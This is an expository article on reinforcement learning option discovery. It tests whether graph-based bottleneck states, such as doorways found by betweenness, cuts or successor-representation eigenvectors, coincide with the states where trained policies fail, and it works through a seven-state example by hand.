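# Do bottleneck states found by option discovery predict where agent policies fail?

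## The question and the background it needs

Option discovery methods look for reusable skills in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a software agent learns from rewards. Many of these methods begin by finding states that are worth being able to reach. The standard example is a building with two rooms joined by one doorway. Every trip between the rooms passes through the doorway, so a skill for getting there is useful for many different tasks, and a method that works properly will mark the doorway as important.

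Suppose someone has to test an agent that has learned to move around this building. Each trial takes time and perhaps a robot, so the tester can run only a few. The skill-finding method has already produced a short list of important states, with the doorway at the top. Starting there would make sense if the states that such methods mark were also the states where trained agents fail. But a doorway can be easy to walk through even though everything has to go through it. Whether agents fail at the important states therefore has to be tested, and stating the question precisely requires some vocabulary.

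### Tasks, policies and values

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may be random, giving each action a probability.

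The return is the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If the future rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. The same action in the same state can therefore have different values under different policies. A mistake reduces the return only slightly if the policy recovers well, but may eliminate it if the policy does not. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest value under optimal play.

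The transition graph keeps the moves of a task and drops the rewards. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, make each state a node and draw an edge from one state to another whenever at least one action has a positive chance of leading from the first to the second. The bare graph therefore records which moves are possible and omits how reliably they work. A slippery threshold that defeats the agent nine times in ten gets the same edge as a dry one. (Some methods put weights on the edges, which restores part of this information.)

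### Options and how methods find them

An option is a skill that lasts several steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave it three parts: a set of states where it may start, a policy, and a stopping rule that gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. Their example is an option for opening a door. It can start only where a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. The agent follows the option's policy until the stopping rule, applied after each step, ends the option, and then the agent chooses again. Formally, a single action counts as a one-step option, but the options worth discovering are longer.

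Sometimes a designer writes the options by hand. Option discovery is the problem of constructing them automatically, which means filling in all three parts for each skill. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, describe the common recipe for the methods that look for bottlenecks:

1. Collect experience of the environment and build the transition graph from the recorded moves.
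2. Identify a set of bottleneck states in the graph.
3. For each of these states, create a new reward that the agent earns only by reaching it.
4. Train a policy to collect that reward, and make the option stop on arrival.

Methods differ mostly in the second step. It is also the only step a tester would use, because it produces a list of states before anyone has trained the option policies.

Researchers designed these methods to help agents learn, not to predict where policies fail. According to Klissarov and colleagues, reaching a bottleneck helps an agent explore because it opens up states that random wandering would seldom find. It also helps the agent work out which earlier choices led to a reward, and it gives the agent skills that still apply when the goal moves. Their survey notes, however, that with a few exceptions, researchers do not understand well how aiming for bottlenecks contributes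 to higher reward or faster planning. An argument that bottlenecks are useful subgoals does not by itself show that they are good places to test a policy.

Option discovery does not always produce a list of states. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) argues that existing methods make skills harder to learn and transfer by assuming that an option's goal is a state to reach. It proposes defining each subgoal by the few features that matter for it and ignoring the rest, so that the goal becomes a set of situations that can differ in other respects. In a video game, one such subgoal might cover every screen where the player has the key, wherever the enemies are. A tester who started from that kind of subgoal would still have to choose which of the many matching situations to try.

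### A seven-state example

A very small version of the two rooms lets the reader check each idea by hand. The left room has three states, L1, L2 and L3, and the right room has R1, R2 and R3. An agent can move directly between any two states in the same room. A door state, D, joins L3 to R1, and the goal is R3.

```
L1 ----- L2              R2 ----- R3 (goal)
  \     /                  \     /
   \   /                    \   /
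    L3 --------- D --------- R1
```

All moves work in both directions, which gives eight two-way edges, and an agent that chooses a neighboring state always goes there. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering R3, which ends the attempt, and 0 for every other move. The graph still includes the edges leading out of R3 because it describes the building, which doesn't depend on where the goal is.

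The shortest path from L1 to the goal goes through L3, D and R1 and takes four moves. The reward comes with the fourth move, so the return is γ³, or 0.729 when γ is 0.9. This is also the action value of moving from L1 to L3, if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Moving from L1 to L2 first adds a move, so its value is γ⁴, about 0.656. An option for reaching the door could start in any state of the left room, go to L3 and then to D, and stop there.

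Removing D from the graph disconnects the two rooms, which makes it a bottleneck in the plainest sense. Every path from L1 to R3 also passes through D's neighbors, L3 and R1, and how much higher D scores than they do depends on the measure used. The agent can still reach R3 from every state, so a wrong move only delays it and can lead to failure only if the tester limits the number of steps.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

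In option discovery, a bottleneck is a state or region that connects parts of the environment. Şimşek and Barto collected three earlier descriptions: regions that an agent visits often in successful attempts and seldom in failed ones, states on the edge of a densely connected area, and states that give access to another part of the environment. The doorway fits all three, and they call it the canonical example. Klissarov and colleagues stress that bottlenecks depend mainly on how the environment's states connect and little on where the reward is, so the same doorway stays useful when the goal moves around the second room.

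The first of the three descriptions fits the others less well because it mentions success. A method that follows it needs an agent's record of good and bad attempts, and a different agent might leave a different record. Shi and Li (2026), in *Topological Necessities*, criticize the older literature as a whole for this dependence on the agent. They argue that earlier methods defined subgoals by the visits, values or policy of the agent that discovered them, which made the subgoals properties of that agent. They propose instead to look for regions that every admissible path to a given goal must cross, whichever agent is traveling. As a test, they computed such regions from recordings of a simple point moving through mazes, then used them unchanged as waypoints for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots in mazes of the same layout. On the humanoid, this approach had the best overall score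 of the methods they compared.

Shi and Li's criticism applies to methods that count visits. It applies less to a score computed on a complete transition graph, which doesn't depend on any agent's habits. In practice, though, the graph is also built from recorded moves, so it omits any doorway that nobody has used. Shi and Li's own regions share this limit because they come from recorded successful attempts. Still, all of this work aims to identify a fact about the task. In the example, D connects the two rooms however well the agent performs, and even when no agent is present.

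In recent work on agents built on language models, "bottleneck" instead means something that holds agents back, and researchers find it by measuring failure. In *GUITAR*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate apps and websites. They draw a graph of screens and the moves between them, but they use "bottleneck states" to mean the small set of states where most failures occur. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) study agents that carry out simulated network intrusions. They define a "trajectory bottleneck" as something that persistently holds back progress in a run or wastes resources. A single failed command counts only if its cause persists or blocks a later step. Under that definition, a bottleneck can be a habit rather than a place, such as making plans that depend on a password the agent never obtained.

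*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses "bottleneck" in both senses. The paper condenses the logs of language-model agents into small graphs whose states are types of step, such as a search or an edit. The introduction refers to "bottleneck states where agents get stuck". In an appendix, the "single critical bottleneck" of a coding agent is the state for plain text in the user's role. This state is a hub: it takes about half of all visits, and without it the graph can reproduce almost none of the recorded behavior. The appendix also defines "structural bottlenecks" as transitions that score high on frequency multiplied by the difference between successful and failed runs, which combines the two senses. Errors in the edit state separate the coding agent's failed runs from its successful ones better than errors in the hub do.

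The failure-based usage is perfectly good English, since a bottleneck in ordinary speech is whatever holds things up. The trouble starts when someone carries a conclusion from one literature to the other:

- Option discovery finds bottlenecks.
- Bottlenecks are where agents fail.
- So option discovery finds where agents fail.

The first line is true if "bottleneck" means a connector, and the second is true by definition if it means a place found by measuring failure. No single meaning makes both lines true without further evidence, and the conclusion depends on that evidence.

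If bottlenecks are identified by measuring where a policy fails, the claim that a policy fails at its bottleneck is true by definition. In the seven-state example, suppose a policy moves well everywhere except in L2, where it usually steps to L1 when it should go to L3. Measuring its failures would identify L2 as the bottleneck. If a second policy's only fault is that it turns back at D, the same procedure would identify D. The claim would be true of both policies, and of any other policy that errs more in some states than in others. A method that uses only the transition graph, which is identical in the two cases, must name the same states for both policies. Its answer is a prediction because it can be right about the second policy and wrong about the first.

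The failure-based meaning of "bottleneck" still leaves open the empirical question of whether an agent will fail next week in the same places it failed last week. That question concerns how stable failures are and does not involve the shape of the graph. The failure-based meaning is also little help to a tester with few trials, because finding such a bottleneck uses up the runs the tester hoped to save.

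### Three properties to compare

From here on "bottleneck" without further comment has the option-discovery meaning, and the places where policies go wrong have a name of their own. The comparison is between three properties that a state may have:

- **Structural bottleneck:** a state that connects regions of the transition graph which are otherwise poorly connected.
- **Critical state:** a state where the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome.
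- **Fragile state:** a state where a particular trained policy errs often, or is easily made to err.

The three kinds of state differ in what information is needed to identify them. Identifying a structural bottleneck takes only the transition graph. Identifying a critical state also takes the reward and some assumption about how the agent will act afterwards, because Q(s,a) depends on both. Moving the goal from R3 to L1 reverses the right choice at D but doesn't change D's place in the graph. Whether a state is fragile also depends on the policy, and retraining the agent on the same task can create or remove a fragile state. A tester who starts from the graph is therefore using the information that is easiest to get to guess at fragile states, which are the hardest to identify.

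## Bottlenecks defined by visits, shortest paths and graph cuts

Some methods for finding bottlenecks count how often an agent passes through a state, some count the shortest paths that run through it, and others look for places where few moves join two large regions. All of them rank the door state D at or near the top in the seven-state example. But they use different information, and small changes to that information can lower D's rank.

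### Visit counts and diverse density

The simplest rule picks the states that an agent visits most often, on the reasoning that it will probably need them again. A plain count also favors states near the start, where an untrained agent wanders. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, instead compared successful runs with failed ones. Their score, diverse density, is high for a state that appears in the successful runs and not in the failed ones. Klissarov and colleagues write it as a product over all recorded runs:

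DD(s) = ∏ P(s in run), over successful runs, × ∏ (1 − P(s in run)), over failed runs

Here P(s in run) is the number of times s appears in the run divided by the run's length. States that score above a threshold become subgoals.

Suppose attempts in the seven-state example end after four moves. The agent has made one successful run (L1, L3, D, R1, R3) and one failed run (L1, L2, L1, L3, L2). D fills one of the five places in the successful run and none in the failed one, so it scores 1/5 × 1 = 0.20. R1 and the goal R3 score the same. L3 appears once in each run, so it scores 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.16. L1 scores 0.12 and L2 scores 0. With so few runs, the measure doesn't distinguish the doorway from the goal.

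If the failed run is instead one in which the agent reaches D and turns back (L1, L3, D, L3, L1), D's score drops to 0.16 and R1's stays at 0.20. So a doorway where the agent makes mistakes scores lower than a doorway it handles well. Diverse density does use information about failure, but it lowers the scores of states that appear in failed runs, while a tester wants those states to score higher.

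Diverse density also needs successful runs, usually many, before it can start. Şimşek and Barto object that it misses bottlenecks that aren't on the way to the current goal. Klissarov and colleagues recount that, a year after diverse density appeared, Stolle and Precup addressed this problem by looking for states that an agent visits repeatedly while solving many tasks with different goals. However, the agent must first learn to solve all those tasks.

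### Betweenness

If the tasks include every possible start and goal, and the agent always takes a shortest path, then counting visits amounts to counting shortest paths. That count needs no agent at all, only the graph. Şimşek and Barto score a state v as follows:

b(v) = Σ (σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ) · wₛₜ, summed over all ordered pairs of different states s and t, neither of them v

In this formula, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v, and wₛₜ is a weight for the pair (s, t). If every weight is 1, the formula gives ordinary betweenness. The subgoals are the local maxima, the states that score at least as high as every state one move away.

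In the example, every trip between one of the three left states and one of the three right states goes through D. Counting both directions, D scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. L3 lies between L1 and L2 and the four states D, R1, R2 and R3, so it scores 2 × 4 × 2 = 16. R1 also scores 16, and the other four states score 0.

D scores only slightly higher than the states beside it, and in a larger room it loses that lead. In Şimşek and Barto's two-room gridworld, the local maxima are the two states beside the doorway, which score slightly higher than the doorway itself. Some shortest paths between squares in the same room pass through the square beside the doorway and add to its score, whereas in the example the shortest path from L1 to L2 doesn't pass through L3. A tester who took the list of local maxima literally would start one step away from the doorway.

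Klissarov and colleagues describe the weight wₛₜ as the expected reward for going from s to t. In the example, only entering R3 earns a reward, so only trips that end at R3 count. R1 has the highest score, 4, because the trips from L1, L2, L3 and D all pass through it. D scores 3 and L3 scores 2. Moving the goal to L1 reverses the order and puts L3 first. The weighted score thus loses some of the independence from the goal that made bottlenecks attractive.

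The weighted measure still doesn't account for mistakes, because it assigns weights to trips and assumes that the agent makes each trip by a shortest path. For example, in their version of Tic-Tac-Toe, Şimşek and Barto gave paths that end in a win a weight of 1 and all other paths a weight of 0. The highest-scoring position was one where the agent, about to move, had two ways to set up a fork (a double threat that wins on the next turn). Nine other local maxima also allowed an immediate fork. If the agent had to block or lose, the losses that could follow did not raise the position's score, although a tester would want to find such positions too.

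Edges can also reflect reward if each move has a penalty and the shortest path is the one with the lowest total penalty. One of Şimşek and Barto's gridworlds has no walls, but the penalty for moving from a dark square is a hundred times that for moving from a light one. Gaps between the dark areas act like doorways, and betweenness finds them. Graph-cut methods miss them because every square still connects to its neighbors as usual.

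### Cuts through the graph

A cut divides the states into two groups. If few edges run between the groups and both groups are large, the states at the border are bottlenecks. In 2002 Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, in *Q-Cut*, turned this idea into a procedure that runs while the agent learns:

1. Make each visited state a node and each observed move a directed edge.
2. Give each edge a capacity.
3. Choose a source and a target, for example the start and the goal.
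4. Find the cut with the smallest total capacity that separates the source from the target.
5. Keep the cut only if the product of the two group sizes, divided by the number of edges between them, is above a threshold.
6. For each edge in the cut, take the state on the target's side as a bottleneck.

The choice of capacity in the second step matters a lot. A capacity equal to the number of times the agent made the move favors the frequently visited area near the start. A constant capacity treats rare and common moves alike. Relative frequency, the share of visits to a state after which the agent made that move, gave the best results.

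In the example, an agent that moves at random leaves L3 in three directions, so the edge from L3 to D has a capacity of 1/3. It leaves D in two directions, so the edge from D to R1 has a capacity of 1/2. The minimum cut between L1 and R3 removes the edge from L3 to D, and the procedure picks D. The cut's quality is 3 × 4 / 1 = 12.

Now take an agent that heads straight for the goal except at two places. At L3 it continues to D nine times in ten, and at D it turns back half the time. The capacities become 0.9 and 0.5, the cheapest cut moves to the edge from D to R1, and the procedure picks R1. The agent's mistakes do affect the result here, but they move the label to the state after the one where the agent errs. (With constant capacities the two edges tie, and the choice between D and R1 is arbitrary.)

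A cut of the whole graph can also include many states that nobody would call bottlenecks. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, give the example of a grid where one shortcut joins two distant squares. Their best cut of the whole grid crosses the shortcut, but it also runs past 20 other states. Their method, L-Cut, builds a small graph from the agent's latest moves only, 500 of them in the experiments. In a graph like that the two ends of the shortcut are more likely to stand out. L-Cut looks for the division into groups A and B with the lowest normalized cut:

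NCut(A,B) = cut(A,B) / vol(A) + cut(B,A) / vol(B)

Here, cut(A,B) is the number of recorded moves from A to B, and vol(A) is the number of all recorded moves that start in A. Each fraction estimates the probability that the agent's next move under its current policy will take it out of its current group. Finding the best division exactly is too slow for large graphs, so L-Cut approximates it with an eigenvector of a matrix that describes the graph, an idea central to the spectral methods.

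Suppose the record contains each possible move in the example once. The left room has seven outgoing moves, one of which leads to D. The other four states have nine, one of which leads back. Separating the left room from the rest cuts one two-way edge and gives a normalized cut of 1/7 + 1/9 = 0.254. Cutting on the other side of D gives the same value, and D is the only state that borders both cuts. Separating L1 alone gives 2/2 + 2/14, or about 1.14, so the measure doesn't favor cutting off a single corner state. However, the rooms are so small that even a random walker leaves the left room on one move in seven. Şimşek and colleagues accepted only cuts below 0.05 in their experiments, so neither cut at D would have qualified.

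Short recordings produce accidental borders, so L-Cut accepts a state as a subgoal only if it has appeared in enough of the small graphs and was at the border in a sufficient share of them. In a two-room gridworld, it found exactly one subgoal in each of 50 trials, which was the doorway in 34 trials and one of the two states next to it in the other 16. Because the edges are weighted by counts of moves, a policy that tends to avoid the door lowers the normalized cut and makes the door look like a sharper bottleneck.

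### Clusters of states

Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, start from regions and get the borders as a by-product. They group states into clusters so as to maximize modularity, which is the sum over all clusters i of

eᵢᵢ − ρaᵢ²

where eᵢᵢ is the share of edge weight that lies inside the cluster and aᵢ is the share that touches it at one end or both. The number ρ sets how strongly the formula favors small clusters. The Louvain algorithm, a standard way to search for such a grouping, begins with every state in its own cluster and moves states between neighboring clusters as long as modularity rises. It then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process, which gives coarser and coarser maps of the same environment. Each skill takes the agent from one cluster to a neighboring one.

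With ρ = 1, the seven-state example scores 0.234 if D joins either room and 0.188 if D forms its own cluster. The better groupings therefore put the border on an edge beside the door, and D is an ordinary member of one room.

Evans and Şimşek compared their Louvain skills with skills that lead to local maxima of betweenness. The two sets overlap a good deal. Both include moving between rooms and, in a simulated taxi task, picking up the passenger. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, every Louvain skill passes through a local maximum, and the highest maxima separate the largest clusters. But many Louvain skills, such as those that move the agent within a single room, have no counterpart among the betweenness skills. Louvain clustering also arranges its skills in levels, and Evans and Şimşek see no clear way to do that with betweenness. For a tester, the finer levels add cluster borders where the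 environment has no doorway or other obvious constriction.

### A detector based on uncertainty

Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations*, detect bottlenecks without a graph. They assume that subgoal states are less predictable than others. Their agent keeps one set of action values that treats each state separately and another that averages over the states within a distance of two. The average helps in the middle of a room, where neighboring states have similar best actions, but is nearly useless near a doorway, where the best actions differ. At every step the method selects the set with the lower free energy, which here combines uncertainty about the best action with penalties for departing from reference policies. It then counts how often the selection switches as the agent enters each state. The method labels a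 state a bottleneck if its count is high and exceeds its neighbors' counts.

In a two-room gridworld where a third of all actions failed at random, the method located the doorway by episode 40. By episode 50 it had also marked states along the best path to the goal. It still found states on the best path when half of the actions failed. The authors argue that a recorded graph becomes unreliable at that noise level. The results were weaker elsewhere. In a nine-room world, the method found only some of the doorways on the way to the goal. In a single room with a hallway, it marked states along the hallway and near the goal, which the authors attribute to early exploration.

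The paper compares its detector with a visit-counting method by showing maps side by side, on the grounds that no quantitative criterion exists for comparing bottleneck detectors. Judging a detector therefore depends partly on whether its map looks right, which in these experiments means whether it shows the doorways. The method is still more relevant to testing agents than connectivity is, because it responds to places where neighboring states need different actions. But it measures how misleading the average over neighbors is, and an agent that uses each state's own values may have no trouble in those places.

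### How the construction of the graph changes the scores

The formulas for betweenness and cuts are exact, but someone has to decide what counts as a state and which moves to include. The table shows betweenness in the seven-state example, recalculated after a single change to the graph or the weights.

| Change | D | L3 | R1 | Other states above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 16 | 16 | none |
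| No recorded moves between L1 and L2 | 18 | 18 | 16 | none |
| The door locks behind the agent (no move from R1 to D) | 9 | 10 | 8 | none |
| A one-way move from L2 to a new dead end | 21 | 20 | 18 | L2: 6 |
| L2 and R2 merged into one state | 1 | 3 | 3 | merged state: 7 |
| Only trips to R3 count | 3 | 2 | 4 | none |

**Missing moves.** The second row removes an edge away from the door, so trips between L1 and L2 must go through L3, which now ties with D. Graphs built from experience usually have such gaps early on. When Evans and Şimşek built their graphs step by step, agents that recomputed all clusters after each update ended up performing better than agents that kept the old clusters and only added new states, because the latter carried early errors forward. Both still learned only slightly more slowly than an agent that had the full graph from the start, so a gap that changes the list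 of bottlenecks need not harm learning much, though it matters more to a tester who relies on the list itself.

**Direction.** A one-way door puts L3 ahead of D. One-way moves are common in practice. In Evans and Şimşek's taxi task, once the agent has picked up the passenger, it can't return to a state where the passenger is still waiting, and the skills between the largest clusters run in only one direction. L-Cut adds up the moves in both directions before it searches for a cut, so it treats a door that locks behind the agent as an ordinary door with less traffic.

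A dead end is a state from which success can no longer be reached. If the graph includes one beside L2, L2's unweighted betweenness rises from 0 to 6, because the measure counts the dead end as a destination like any other and six trips to it pass through L2. Weighting trips by expected reward removes the increase, since a trip to the dead end earns nothing. If the recording stops when the agent fails, the dead end may never become a node.

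*RewardFlow* (2026), which estimates rewards for individual actions from a graph of recorded runs, makes several of these choices explicit. It leaves invalid actions out of the paths, so repeating impossible commands in a state doesn't add to the routes through that state. It also marks branches from which no recorded run reached success. Such a branch may be a true dead end, or the recorded agents may have failed to recover even though recovery was possible.

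**Merging.** Suppose the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and L2 and R2 look the same. Treating them as one state creates a passage between the rooms that doesn't exist, and D drops from 18 to 1. Merging too little breaks the graph into separate chains, as when a running clock on the screen makes nearly every observation different. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* reports a related problem in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Two agents had the same fixed set of subgoals, but one counted a subgoal as reached only if the whole image matched, while the other checked only the features that mattered. The paper attributes the first agent's difficulties to goal regions that were probably too small for it to learn to reach.

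When states are continuous, researchers must also decide how to build the graph. For a game in which a ball rolls between obstacles, Evans and Şimşek sampled 4,000 positions and joined each to its ten nearest neighbors by straight-line distance. The resulting clusters reflected the obstacles. But because the edges depend only on distance, one could join two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall that the ball can't pass through. Evans and Şimşek say that how to merge states well remains an open problem for all graph-based methods.

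### What the methods were built to improve

The experiments behind these methods mostly measure how fast an agent learns. With Q-Cut, an agent in a two-room maze improved noticeably within two or three episodes, compared with about 25 for a method based on visit counts. Şimşek and Barto gave one agent skills that lead to local maxima of betweenness and another the same number of skills with random subgoals. The random skills helped in some environments, but much less than the betweenness skills. Evans and Şimşek's Louvain skills beat skills based on betweenness in five of six environments. The exception was Towers of Hanoi, where no set of skills helped much. Other aims of these methods are faster planning and transfer to new goals.

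The reported outcomes are steps to the goal and total reward, which don't show where a trained policy goes wrong or loses time. In Şimşek and Barto's experiments, the policy for reaching each subgoal was also optimal by design. While the agent followed that policy to a bottleneck, random slips could push it off course, but it couldn't choose a bad action.

The scores also don't measure errors, how likely they are or how serious they would be. Unweighted betweenness is calculated from numbers of shortest paths, and an unweighted cut from numbers of edges and states. When edges are weighted by recorded frequencies, the scores do depend on the agent's behavior, but wrong turns count the same way as right ones.

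*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies tasks with several agents and defines a bottleneck as a minimum directed cut between the starting states and the goal states. In its gridworld, agents have to block laser beams so that others can cross, and crossing normally earns no reward. The researchers added a shared reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The agents then learned a good policy much faster. Delaying the new reward by a few steps made the learned policies worse, and longer delays made them worse still. Although the lasers blocked the same routes throughout, how hard they were to learn to cross depended on when the reward arrived, which an unweighted graph doesn't record.

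## What the eigenvectors of the successor representation mark

L-Cut approximates its best cut with an eigenvector, a list of numbers with one entry per state. Later methods compute closely related eigenvectors from a matrix called the successor representation. In the seven-state example, one of these eigenvectors changes sign at the door state D. But the options researchers usually build from it end deep inside the rooms, so a tester who started there would miss the doorway.

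### Counting expected visits

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table of how often an agent can expect to visit each state from each other state. Fix a policy and let P be its transition matrix, whose entry P(s,s′) is the probability that an agent in s will be in s′ one step later. The entries of P² give the same probabilities for two steps, those of P³ for three steps, and so on. Adding them up, with a discount γ for each step, gives

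Ψ = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the starting state as one visit.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent moves through the seven-state example, choosing each neighboring state with equal probability. Every row of Ψ then adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 discounted visits. For an agent that starts in L1, about 7.1 of these fall in the left room, 1.0 at D and 1.9 in the right room. For an agent that starts at D, about 3.9 fall in each room and 2.1 at D.

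An agent can also learn Ψ without knowing P. After each move from s to s′, it shifts its estimate for s a little toward one visit to s plus γ times its current estimate for s′. Multiplying Ψ by the immediate reward in each state gives the value of every state under the policy (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021, *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*). Ψ contains no information about rewards.

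### The eigenvectors in the seven-state example

An eigenvector of P is a list e that P only rescales, so that Pe = λe for some number λ, its eigenvalue. For the random walk, this means that the average of e over a state's neighbors is λ times the state's own entry. Every eigenvector of P is also an eigenvector of Ψ, because

(I − γP)e = (1 − γλ)e, and therefore Ψe = e / (1 − γλ).

The discount factor changes the eigenvalues of Ψ but not its eigenvectors. A larger λ gives a larger eigenvalue of Ψ, so the order of the eigenvectors stays the same. The table shows the three eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled so that its largest entry is 1.

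| Eigenvector | L1, L2 | L3 | D | R1 | R2, R3 | Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.76 | −1 | 0.879 | 4.79 |
| Third | −0.42 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.23 | −0.42 | 0.229 | 1.26 |

The second eigenvector is easy to check by hand. Its entries are 1 at L1 and L2, an unknown a at L3, 0 at D, and the negatives of the left room's values in the right room. The condition at L1 is (1 + a)/2 = λ, and at L3 it is 2/3 = λa. Together they give a² + a = 4/3, so a is 0.758 and λ is 0.879.

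The first eigenvector is constant, so it carries no information about the building. The second is fairly flat inside each room and steepest at the bottleneck, the door D, where it crosses zero. It falls by 0.24 from L1 to L3, then by 0.76 from L3 to D and again from D to R1. Its highest and lowest entries are deep inside the rooms, and only the third eigenvector peaks at D.

These vectors are closely related to those that graph-cut methods use. Let W be the matrix of edge weights and K the diagonal matrix of each state's total edge weight. The normalized graph Laplacian is K^(−1/2)(K − W)K^(−1/2). A random walk has the transition matrix P = K⁻¹W, so if e is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, then K^(1/2)e is an eigenvector of the Laplacian with eigenvalue 1 − λ. The vectors with the largest eigenvalues under Ψ therefore correspond to those with the smallest under the Laplacian. Machado,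 Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) prove this relation in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* and credit it to earlier work by Stachenfeld and colleagues. They add that the factor K^(1/2) makes no difference when every state has the same number of actions, as in most gridworlds. In the seven-state example, L3 has three neighbors and L1 has two, so the factor raises L3's entry from 0.76 to 0.93 of L1's, while D's stays at 0.

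The proof assumes that the agent moves at random and can undo every move. One-way doors break the second assumption. The eigenvectors of Ψ can then have complex entries, which can't be ranked to find the highest or lowest state. Machado, Barreto and colleagues ran into complex entries after adding options to some states and not to others, and they averaged Ψ with its transpose to avoid them. That works for their symmetric gridworlds, but in a building where a door locks behind the agent, averaging would hide the fact that the agent can't go back.

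Although Ψ depends on the policy, its eigenvectors can fail to reveal that a policy handles the door badly. Suppose the agent in the example still wanders at random everywhere except at D, where it turns back to L3 nine times in ten. The eigenvalue is still 0.879, and the entry at D is still 0. The only change is that the entries in the right room become nine times as large as those in the left. A method that looks for the zero crossing would pick D whether the agent turns back there half the time or nearly always.

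### Eigenoptions run away from the door

An eigenoption is an option that climbs or descends one of these eigenvectors. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea and built each option as follows:

1. Compute an eigenvector e of the graph Laplacian.
2. Give the agent a reward of e(s′) − e(s) for moving from s to s′.
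3. Train a policy to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards.
4. Stop the option in any state from which the agent can earn no further positive reward, and let it start in every other state.

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so each one yields two options, one that moves toward higher values and one that moves toward lower values. In the seven-state example, the second eigenvector gives one option that ends in L1 or L2 and another that ends in R2 or R3. An agent that starts in R3 and follows the option to L1 or L2 earns 0.24, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.24 on its four moves, before discounting. It earns the most on the moves into and out of the door, but it doesn't stop there. The third eigenvector is the first to give an option that ends at D.

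In a larger environment, the doorway appears even later. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling tested an open room, an I-shaped maze and four connected rooms. In the four rooms, the first eigenoptions led to individual rooms, and the fifth was the first to stop at the entrance of a doorway. Machado and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since many environments have no obvious bottlenecks and the method still finds useful behavior in them, such as walking down a corridor or into a corner.

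Bottleneck options and eigenoptions also differ in their training signal. A bottleneck option rewards the agent only when it reaches the bottleneck, and Klissarov and colleagues note that some methods let the option start only on the side that leads there. An eigenoption rewards progress at almost every step and can start almost anywhere. Computing the eigenvectors exactly requires a list of all states, so methods for larger problems train neural networks to approximate them. *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025) traces these methods up to recent versions that are less sensitive to training settings.

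The first eigenoptions end in states that a random walk takes a long time to reach from the other end of the building. A policy trained on randomly collected experience would have few training examples from these states, which is a reason to test it there even if they are not bottlenecks. None of these experiments checked whether policies err more often in these states.

### Doorway options can make exploration worse

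Machado, Bellemare and Bowling also compared eigenoptions with options that lead to bottlenecks. They measured diffusion time, the expected number of steps between two randomly chosen states when the agent picks at random among its single moves and its options. For the four rooms, they wrote four bottleneck options by hand, one per room, each leading to the nearest doorway. Adding these options to the single moves increased the diffusion time. To reach an outer corner, an agent needs many single moves in a row, and whenever it picks an option, it walks back to a doorway.

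The first few eigenoptions had the same effect, so the problem isn't limited to doorways. Exploration improved once there were enough options that ended in different places. In later experiments on four rooms, Machado and colleagues needed 12 eigenoptions before the agent explored better than it did with single moves. They also found that a small set of options could raise the average diffusion time enormously while barely affecting the median, because a few states became almost impossible to reach while most pairs of states stayed within easy reach of each other.

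Diffusion time measures how an agent wanders, so it doesn't show how quickly the agent learns to reach a goal. In separate experiments in the 2017 study, agents trained to reach various goals in the four rooms. Agents with 64 eigenoptions learned faster than agents with doorway options when the goal was far from the doorways. Doorway options were more competitive when the goal was nearer a doorway.

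In *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, Kotamreddy and Machado (2025) repeated the comparison with agents that also learned how valuable each option was. In gridworlds with four and nine rooms, agents learned faster with eigenoptions than with bottleneck options for nearly all combinations of start and goal. The comparison slightly favors eigenoptions, because the researchers tuned the number of eigenoptions but used every available bottleneck option.

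They then separated exploration from credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier choices led to a reward. During training, the agents used only single moves, but they updated the values of all options that would have made the same moves. After each episode, the researchers tested how quickly the agent reached the goal when it could use its options. Agents with eigenoptions were faster at first, but they sometimes kept taking roundabout routes for longer than agents with bottleneck options. The researchers find this unsurprising because bottleneck options tend to be shorter, and a trip between rooms has to pass through a doorway, so an option that leads to a doorway can be part of the best route.

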